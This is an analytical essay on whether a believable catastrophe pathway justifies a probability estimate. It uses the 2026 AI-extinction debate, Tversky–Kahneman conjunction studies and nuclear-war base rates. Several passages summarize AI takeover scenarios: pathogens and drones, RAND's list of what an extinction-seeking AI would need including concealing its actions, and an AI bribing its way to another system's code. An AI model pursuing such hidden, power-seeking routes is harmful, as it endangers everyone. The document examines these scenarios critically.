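# Whether a Plausible Pathway to Catastrophe Justifies a Probability

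## What a plausibility argument claims

A plausibility argument is an argument that an outcome deserves a non-negligible probability because a believable sequence of steps, called a pathway, leads to it. Each step is an event that must happen for the pathway to reach its end. A probability is non-negligible if it is large enough to change some stated decision, given what is at stake. People have made such arguments about nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and engineered pandemics, and now make them about artificial intelligence. Critics often grant that a pathway is believable but deny that this is enough to establish a probability.

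The argument reached a very large public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend), then publicly backed Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, Gaydio reported. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which might arrive once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Hubinger did not explain how such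 a system would kill everyone, GDN Online noted.

Part of the quarrel that followed was about motive. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, gave some credit to the theory that warnings of doom are good advertising, but also quoted an Anthropic researcher who swore that the fear was real. Sincerity doesn't settle much, since a person can sincerely believe a number that nothing supports. The more useful complaint was about the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wanted researchers to keep warning people but leave out the percentages, because no data or model supported them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like, and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who finds 10% "not unreasonable" but also thinks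 that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### The argument as premises and conclusion

In general form the argument runs like this:

1. There is a pathway that ends in the catastrophe.
2. Each step is believable once the earlier steps have happened. Someone or something would have the means and a reason, and nothing we know rules it out.
3. No existing safeguard would reliably break the sequence.
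4. So the catastrophe has a non-negligible probability.
5. The loss would be so great that even a low probability justifies effort to prevent it.
6. So people should make that effort now.

Fill in the steps for superintelligent AI and it becomes:

1. Companies will build AI that exceeds human intelligence. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, defends this premise simply: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and nobody has a compelling reason to think that progress will stop just short of the human level.
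2. They will build it before they know how to align it. Hubinger's post concedes that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.
3. People will then lose control of it permanently. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, told readers to expect this if the alignment problem stays where it is.
4. The uncontrolled system will kill everyone. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, tells one version, which Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes at length: the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.
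5. So human extinction within a decade or so is probable enough to act on.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) distinguishes loss of control from a pathway in which people use AI as a weapon. In the second pathway, a group wants to cause mass death but lacks the skill, an AI system supplies the skill, the developer's safeguards fail, and the resulting pathogen spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. The premises are quite different from those about loss of control, but the argument has the same general form, and the step from line 3 to line 4 of that form is just as open to challenge.

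Some critics never reach that move because they reject a premise. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) challenges the fourth step of the superintelligence pathway. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to human extinction, and Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. This is a factual dispute, so better evidence about weapons, war and survival could in principle narrow it.

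Gold's objection would stand even if Marcus's were answered. Someone can accept that every step could happen and still have no idea whether the chance is 10% or 0.001%. Hubinger's post claims both that AI *could* kill all humans and that the chance is over 10%. The first claim is much easier to defend, and the post doesn't argue from it to the second, though a post on X isn't really the place for that. Christiano's wording shifts in a similar way. He *expects* permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, and adds that most people *could* die if that happens, which is compatible with a chance of either 1% or 60%.

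Defenders of plausibility arguments reasonably reply that many people give extinction by AI a probability of almost zero because they can't see how it would happen. A plausible pathway removes that reason, so these people should revise their estimate, though it is far from obvious by how much.

If the fifth line holds, the probability may not have to be large. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is undecided about how worried to be, but he argues in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of everyone alive. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the 0.1% reduction, so it gives no reason to believe that the work would lower the chance by that much. How small a chance people may ignore is a separate question.

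### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible if neither logic nor the known laws of nature rule it out. Nearly every catastrophe anyone has imagined meets this very weak condition. An event is plausible if people can also describe how it would come about, through mechanisms they have reason to believe in. To say how probable it is, they need to give a number, or at least a range, and the period it covers.

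An event can be plausible and still very improbable. In a lottery with ten million tickets, a particular ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, but nothing about its winning is implausible. The machine works, the ticket is in the draw, some ticket has to win, and each step is of a kind that happens every week. It is also possible to estimate a probability without knowing a pathway. A mechanic may give an old car a 40% chance of failing its inspection, because about 40% of such cars do, without being able to say which part will fail.

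### Frequencies and credences

The word "probability" itself has two meanings, and a good deal of the 2026 dispute came from mixing them up.

A probability can be a frequency, which is the share of repeated trials that have a given outcome. If you repeatedly draw a ball from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones, putting it back each time, about 40% of the draws will be white. The odds of dying in a plane crash are also a frequency, and Shendruk (2026) notes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that they are based on a century of flight records. A probability can also be a credence, which is one person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident in it as in drawing the only white ball from an urn of ten.

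AI has never caused human extinction, and no one would survive to record it if it did, so there is no observed frequency on which to base a probability. Hubinger's 10%, like everyone else's figure, can therefore only be a credence. Shendruk thinks this is enough to dismiss the number as "a hunch with a percent sign."

That goes too far, because people routinely assign credences to unique events. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends the practice, with examples that include the 2024 election, a landing on Mars before 2050, and the destruction of humanity by AI. An election can't be rerun a thousand times, but people still give odds on it and find them useful. Pinker himself uses the odds of another one-time event to show how extreme Alexander's own estimate for AI extinction is (between one in five and one in three). He remarks that it is higher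 than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market. The real difference is that bets on the nomination will be settled in 2028, while nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out.

A person may therefore hold a credence about a unique event, but others can't tell from the number alone how the person reached it. An estimate of 10% could come from ten years of modelling or from one alarming podcast. Listeners tend to assume the modelling because, as Valentine (2026) explains in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, most probabilities they meet, in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from an established procedure. An expert who states a probability so implies that a procedure exists. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser's 0.05% chance of ruin was a guess,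 even an honest one. Valentine suggests that researchers say outright that no good models exist and that the figure is what they would give if forced, but admits that people who quote the figure rarely include the caveat. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, is harsher and argues that doom forecasters' charts and simulations give an "illusory objectivity".

A credence can still be useful for decisions. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that their brakes will fail should first ask whether they have any basis for that number. But if they really are 10% confident, they shouldn't drive, wherever the number came from.

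### Outcome, cause and deadline

No one can assess an estimate without knowing what it estimates. The figures circulating during the dispute were about quite different things. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a figure from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, while Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports a warning from Christiano that gives no figure.

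| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | over 10% | Axios |
| Hubinger, earlier | "existential risk from AI" | none stated | about 80% | Wright |
| Alexander | AI drives humans extinct | none stated | one in five to one in three | Pinker |
| Shlegeris | normal life ends for the reader, through death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | within a year | maybe 20% | Wennerberg |
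| Christiano | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | "meaningful risk" | Chivers |

The large difference between Hubinger's two figures may not reflect a change of mind. An existential catastrophe includes extinction but also any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which could leave billions alive, and the 80% has no deadline. Shlegeris is less gloomy relative to Hubinger than his figure suggests, because it would also count a major war.

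Vague outcomes make this worse. Benthall (2026) quoted another researcher's warning about "the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asked what could be *similarly* bad to extinction. He also complained that "AI" doesn't name a precise hazard. If a government uses an AI-designed pathogen in a war, it is defensible to attribute the deaths to AI, biology or war, but a person who counts them under all three headings and adds up the risks has counted them three times.

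The size of the outcome matters most. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people, or sixteen million times as many as in an event with 50 deaths. Extinction is harder still to bring about, since it requires the death of every person, including those in remote or protected places. *AI 2027* therefore includes drones to deal with people in bunkers and submarines. Any event that kills everyone also kills 10%, and any event that kills 10% also kills 50, so the probability can only stay the same or fall as the threshold rises. Evidence that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals could kill 50 people is good evidence about 50 deaths, but it is not enough to support a claim about extinction.

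The small events are still worth forecasting. Harford describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to 10% of the world's population. People can observe disasters at the lower end of that range and may learn something from them about the upper end.

Deadlines are easily misreported. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk reported Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction by 2030.

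### From an annual chance to a cumulative one

To see how much a slip like that matters, one has to convert between periods. If a catastrophe has probability *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An annual risk of 1% gives a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, over 50 years. Adding 1% fifty times would give 50%, which is too high because it counts some histories more than once. Over ten years, the same annual risk gives a probability of 9.6%.

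On this formula, a 10% risk over ten years is a little more than 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. If the whole 10% falls before 2031, the annual risk more than doubles, to about 2.4%.

The formula assumes that the risk is constant and that the years are independent, so a year without a catastrophe doesn't change the probability of one the next year. The first assumption looks wrong for AI on Hubinger's view that the risk is low now and will rise with superintelligence. The chance by 2030 then depends on when he expects superintelligence to arrive, and nobody can work that out from the 10%.

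The failure of the independence assumption is harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the annual risk is 2% and that it is zero. The average is 1%, which would give a 39% chance of catastrophe over 50 years if the years were independent. But the forecaster's chance is only 32%, half of the 64% that a 2% annual risk would give. Each safe year is some evidence that the true risk is zero, so the forecaster's estimate of the annual risk falls as safe years accumulate.

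### Conditional probability, prior and likelihood ratio

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Christiano's warning is conditional in this way. He expects permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better alignment. To use invented numbers, someone might put the chance that companies do this at 40% and the chance of losing control if they do at 50%. The chance that both happen is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Someone else might agree about the 50% but put the chance that companies do this at only 2%, and arrive at 1%. Reporting either view as a "50% chance of losing control" would be wrong, because the 50% applies only if companies build superintelligence without better alignment.

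A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering some piece of evidence. Suppose a house catches fire on one night in a thousand. Someone who wakes at 3 a.m. and has not yet heard or smelled anything should start from a prior of 0.1%.

Now the smoke alarm goes off. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 1% of nights without one, the ratio is 95. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio gives 95 to 999, which is a probability of about 9%. A fire is still unlikely, but the risk is high enough that everyone should get out of bed.

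If burnt toast and steam set off the same alarm on half of all nights without a fire, the ratio drops to 1.9 and the probability of a fire to about 0.2%, even though the alarm is just as loud. A believable pathway to catastrophe is also evidence, and its weight depends on how easily people could have written an equally believable one for a catastrophe that was never going to happen.

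## What a believable story adds to a probability

Nobody has counted how often people can write a believable pathway to a catastrophe that never comes, so any figure is a guess. A danger is real here if it will end in the catastrophe during the period in question, and false if it won't. As an example, the prior might be 0.1%, and someone might be able to write a believable story for 95% of real dangers and 50% of false ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.9 (95% divided by 50%), and a believable story would raise the probability to about 0.19%.

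The story has almost doubled the probability, but the odds against the catastrophe are still more than 500 to 1.

The 50% guess matters most. Raising the 95% to 100% would only increase the ratio to 2. If people could write a believable story for 5% of false dangers, the ratio would be 19 and the probability 1.9%. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% would require a ratio of 111, which means that fewer than one in a hundred false dangers could have an equally believable story. It's hard to believe the rate is anywhere near that low. Thriller writers regularly invent believable catastrophes. A writer can also replace any step that looks weak, and readers see only the version that worked.

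A second story about the same danger adds less than the first. Multiplying the ratios for five stories, each with a ratio of 1.9, would raise a probability from 0.1% to 2.4%. But this would overstate the evidence, because someone who has already written about a rogue AI with a pathogen can quickly replace the pathogen with drones, whether or not the danger is real.

Failing to find a story can be stronger evidence than finding one. With the same numbers, a thorough search would find no story for 5% of real dangers and 50% of false ones. The ratio is 0.1, so finding no story would cut the probability from 0.1% to 0.01%.

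### When a story counts for more

A believable story raises a probability more if people had good reason to expect that there wouldn't be one. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that no physically workable route to some catastrophe exists, and would put the chance of the catastrophe at 2% if one did. Her overall estimate is 0.2%. If someone then shows her a workable route, her estimate rises tenfold, to 2%. It rises no further because the 2% already includes her other doubts, such as whether anyone would take the route and whether defences would hold.

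Failed attempts to refute a pathway are also evidence for it. Suppose that knowledgeable sceptics would find no fatal flaw in 90% of pathways that are real dangers, but also in 10% of those that are not. Their failure to find a flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a probability of 0.1% to about 0.9%. This holds only if the sceptics would have published any flaw they found. If those who find flaws lose interest and don't publish, readers will hear only from those who found none.

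The research organisation RAND ran a similar test for AI. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) reports that a team of three sceptics started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. They then looked for ways an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

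The team judged that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The explosions would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100%. The AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

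Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would leave them nowhere. That amount is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

The team also listed four things the AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone, but he gives no probability. His team doubted that the usual forecasts, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, were of much use to policymakers.

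This partly provides the explanation that Marcus said he had never seen. It should also carry some weight because the people who produced it had expected a different result. But they asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, so their answer is relevant to the last step of the superintelligence pathway and gives no reason to change one's mind about the first three.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on extinction risk, replied that RAND had overlooked a simpler route. An AI that had already taken control of humanity could order some people to kill the others, or have a small group build the weapons under a false pretext, and it would have no need to hurry. The Observatory cites historical genocides as proof that killing a population is easy for whoever controls it. Those genocides usually left survivors, so they do little to answer RAND's strongest doubts,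 which are about the last isolated communities. Unlimited time does weaken those doubts about the pathway's last step, but only if the AI's control is permanent, which makes the third step harder.

### The effect of detail

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, and nearly always makes it less so. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, because whenever both happen, each happens. For example, "An earthquake causes a flood that drowns a thousand people" is less probable than "A flood drowns a thousand people," which also includes floods caused by hurricanes and burst dams.

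Adding an event to a story can't make it more probable, but people often judge that it does, even when they are forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average answer (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together.

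The pattern recurred with other topics. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and that of the same fall accompanied by a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In a parallel study of 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a deadly flood somewhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

An experiment about motive comes closest to the way people write catastrophe scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was again under investigation, and asked them to rank the likelihood of what the police might find. For half of the students, the list included the possibility that Mr P. had killed an employee. For the rest, he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% ranked the killing without a motive as more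 likely than that Mr P. was a drug addict, but 50% did so when the motive was included. In similar problems, a motive tended to have the same effect if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. Intermediate steps that meet these conditions could make a catastrophe scenario seem more likely in the same way.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. The forecasters in Istanbul may have been right that an invasion of Poland would wreck relations between the superpowers, but that would not make the invasion itself likely.

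The two groups in the Istanbul experiment were separate, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. A more charitable reading may be that the first group hadn't thought of Poland and the second, once reminded of it, made the better estimate. In that case, the first group's 0.14% was the mistake. The experiment can't settle this because it shows only that the two averages are inconsistent.

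But forgetfulness can't explain the most famous experiment in the paper, about a woman called Linda. 142 students read that Linda was outspoken, had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about discrimination. They were then asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Both statements were in front of them, and 85% picked the second. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose it. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale, 36% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed these problems to elicit the error, so the percentages don't measure how often people make it in ordinary life.

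People are less likely to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a general one when they think in counts instead of percentages. One group of students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students were asked how many men out of 100 instead, the error rate fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions. Someone judging a catastrophe scenario could similarly imagine a thousand versions of the next decade, estimate in how many of them AI kills everyone, and only then estimate in how many of those it happens as the scenario describes.

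Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and helping to set bounds on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating that probability.

Details can also serve a legitimate purpose, such as answering an objection. The drones in *AI 2027* answer an obvious one, and that may reasonably raise a reader's estimate that AI could kill everyone *somehow*, even though the ending with drones is less probable than that general outcome. For the same reason, a critic who shows that the scenario's chemical spray wouldn't work has ruled out only that ending, not the other ways AI could kill everyone.

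### The effect of a longer list

An author can also make an outcome seem more probable by listing the ways it could happen. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" describes the same deaths as "death from natural causes", but people judge it more probable. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their experiments, replacing a general description of an outcome with a list of its parts, which they call unpacking, raised the outcome's judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowered it. People's estimates added up to 100% when there were only two possibilities, but when there were more, the estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole.

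People can overestimate even when they have no reason to take the question as a hint. A list that mentions heart disease might suggest that heart disease is important, so Tversky and Koehler tested a question without such a hint. They told people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

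A list can also remind people of causes they had forgotten, in which case the higher estimate may be the better one. An outside observer would find it difficult to tell whether the list had usefully reminded people or inflated their judgement.

This makes it tricky to judge what Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, achieve. Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. They wrote the paper for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask, "But how?" They sort all such events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. An event counts as intentional even if whoever started it meant to kill only some people. Each of the five categories gets a story:

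- Nobody intends it. Robots gain legal rights, come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters, and cover farmland with solar panels and machinery until most people starve.
- States intend it. Governments give drone fleets automatic orders to retaliate, and one border violation sets off a chain of counterattacks that ends in a world war.
- An institution intends it. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases pathogens for which only its staff have a vaccine.
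- Individuals intend it. Groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack with AI systems in a simulated world and then carry it out.
- AI intends it. A social media system gets hold of the code of a more general AI by sending a robot with a bag of cash to one of the developer's employees. The two systems take over the internet, win a war with the help of human allies and eventually use the survivors as raw material.

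Critch and Tsimerman correctly call their five categories exhaustive, since every killing is either intended by someone or by nobody. But an exhaustive list of the ways something could happen doesn't show how likely it is. The paper gives no probabilities and presents its stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid. A reader who finishes all five will probably think extinction more likely than before. Some of that increase may be justified, but support theory predicts an increase even if the reader has learned nothing new.

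Their outcome is also easier to reach than RAND's, because they define omnicide as the death of all *or almost all* humans. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would meet that definition but not RAND's.

The story about individuals covers the hardest part in half a sentence. Critch and Tsimerman grant that such a plan would normally have many points of failure, but in their story the attackers practice in the simulation and "work out all the potential issues". One of those issues is how to reach the people who hide, which RAND's team couldn't solve. A story can be believable throughout because it covers its least probable step too briefly for anyone to object.

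Readers can correct for a one-sided list by also listing ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles may keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten everyone. Governments may ban the research. Very powerful systems may have goals that give them no reason to kill anyone, or people may detect and disable the dangerous ones. Five vivid stories about each of these would probably make extinction seem less likely again, but those stories would deserve as much suspicion as the ones about extinction.

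### When nobody can picture a route

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because no route to it comes to mind. Failing to find a route is good evidence against the outcome after a thorough search, but weak evidence after five minutes' thought. Suppose a casual thinker would fail to find a route for 80% of real dangers and 90% of false ones. Failing to find one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which lowers a probability of 0.1% to about 0.09%, a negligible change.

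People are bad at noticing how little they have searched. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. On average, students asked for words ending in "-ing" listed 6.4, and those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter listed 2.9. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, but "-ing" is much easier to search for. When asked how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, people gave median estimates of 13.4 for "-ing" words and 4.7 for the larger group. People who judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind will overrate what is easy to imagine and underrate the rest.

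Thinking in scenarios has a similar bias. It favours an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. If 200 routes each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and no two can happen together, their combined probability is 2%. Someone who looks at them one at a time, and rightly finds each far-fetched, could dismiss all 200.

Gowers candidly describes a mistake of this kind. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would have to want to kill us, and so would first need to have wants. He now classes the arguments he made then as "layer-1" arguments, which people think of when they first consider a subject and which others have long been able to answer.

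One such reply is Critch and Tsimerman's first story, in which nobody sets out to kill humanity but farming becomes less profitable than solar power. A single workable route without a hostile machine refutes the claim that every route to extinction requires one, even if that route depends on something as unlikely as robots getting the vote. For the same reason, Vermeer's remark that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident applies only to the scenarios RAND studied, all of which began with an AI trying to kill everyone.

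Some defenders argue that nobody should expect to know how a catastrophe would unfold. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess master without foreseeing a single move, and people facing a superintelligence would be in the same position. But the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of masters beating beginners, and humanity has no such record with superintelligence. The comparison shows that being unable to foresee how humanity would lose is no reason to feel safe. It doesn't establish how likely humanity is to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, or whether such a conflict will occur.

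### From a disaster to a permanent end

A pathway can be mostly convincing and still stop short of extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use failure-mode analysis, which traces how a failure could begin and spread, and which barriers would have to fail. In their main illustration, an AI-related process does real damage, the damage spreads, attempts to intervene fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. The survivors then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each transition, since evidence for one "does not automatically support the entire pathway".

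They distinguish three permanent endings: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. Write *C* for a civilisation-wide catastrophe involving AI, *E* for any of the three endings, and *Q* for the chance of avoiding all of them once *C* has happened. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 5%. If *Q* is 98%, the first term is 0.1%, and if *Q* is 80%, it is 1%. Two people could agree on every step up to the catastrophe and still reach estimates that differ tenfold because they disagree about recovery. A story that ends at the catastrophe doesn't help the reader choose between those estimates.

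The second term covers endings that come about without a disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they had no realistic way of taking the decisions back. Leaving this term out means treating its probability as zero. But people often delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back, so the argument also has to explain why they would lose that power for good.

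Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula and stress that it is only a bookkeeping device. They would rather researchers estimate narrower probabilities, such as the chance that overseers notice a specified dangerous behaviour in time to stop it.

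## Starting from the historical record

A believable story can only multiply a prior, so the prior has to come first. People usually look for it in a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If 1% of dams of a certain type have failed, 1% is a sensible prior for the next one. A catastrophe that has never happened has a base rate of zero, which is useless as a prior because no evidence can raise it.

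Nuclear war is a good case for showing what to do instead. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Hiroshima held its 81st anniversary ceremony in August 2026 (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*), so the record is 81 years without another use.

### Three numbers from 81 quiet years

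The oldest method is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 1770s. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, its chance on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) under the rule. For nuclear use that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. According to *A Natural Law of Succession*, this is the correct answer for someone who initially considers every possible risk, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. Laplace applied the rule to some 5,000 years of sunrises and got a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun wouldn't rise tomorrow. Because the rule uses only the count, this is far higher than the chance anyone who knows a little astronomy would give.

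The Jeffreys estimate is (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year. Its prior puts more weight on risks very close to 0 or 100%.

Both methods in effect add imaginary years to the record. Laplace's rule adds one year with a nuclear attack and one without, and Jeffreys adds half a year of each. Since the real record contains no attacks, the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary years, so the Jeffreys estimate is roughly half of Laplace's.

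The third method, the rule of three, gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. When three events are expected on average, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) works through this calculation. Over 81 years, three expected events correspond to an annual risk of 3/81, or 3.7%. If the annual risk were higher, 81 years without an event would have had less than a 5% chance.

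| Method | Calculation | Result per year | Starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/83 | 1.2% | all levels of risk equally likely |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/82 | 0.6% | extra weight on risks near 0 and 100% |
| Rule of three | 3/81 | at most 3.7% | none, but it gives only a limit |

The probability of a risk level depends on how probable that level was before seeing the data, as well as on the data. Reading the last row as a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.7% is therefore a mistake, and *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* calls the equivalent mistake in physics a fallacy.

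That prior matters a great deal here. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a statistical study of whether large wars have become rarer, uses the Beta distribution, the family that includes both Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) could pick another member of the family, equivalent to having seen one attack in 1,000 imaginary years. After 81 actual years without an attack, their estimate would be 1/1,081, or 0.09%, barely below the 0.1% they started with.

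The historical record can't settle how low the annual risk is, because most low risks would make 81 years without a catastrophe unsurprising. At 10% a year, the chance of such a run is about 1 in 5,000, so the record all but rules out a risk that high. The chance is 44% at 1% a year and 99% at 0.01% a year. The likelihood ratio between these two lower risks is only 2.2, although one is a hundred times the other.

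Research on ordinary wars faces the same difficulty. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated the wars of 1823 to 2003 on the assumption that the risk never changed. Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long as the real one after 1940, so the long peace isn't necessarily evidence that large wars have become less likely. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century.

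### What the count leaves out

All three methods treat the years as independent and equally risky, but some years are clearly riskier than others. In the autumn of 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon there within 12 months. Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, gave 5% about six weeks later. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists both forecasts. No attack followed, which was the more likely outcome under either forecast. Laplace's rule would have given between 1.2% and 1.3% that year, as in any recent year.

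The starting date is also a choice. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that including 1945 gives a historical rate of one nuclear war in 72 years rather than zero. Laplace's rule would then now give 2/84, or 2.4%, twice the earlier answer. They think the Second World War is a poor guide because the bomb was invented during it and nobody could retaliate. That's a good reason to leave 1945 out, but it also counts against including the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had few bombs or none.

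### Near misses as partial data

Sorting years only into war and no war throws away a lot of information. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the coin teetered on its edge before it fell. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), Hellman argues that a coin that often teeters is more dangerous than one that always falls flat, even if both have landed only on tails.

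Hellman's best example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had never had a fatal crash before July 2000, when a single crash made it statistically the most dangerous airliner in the world because it had made so few flights. In that crash a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Engineers could have seen the danger beforehand, because Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. For the last two steps, they could have used data from fires on other aircraft.

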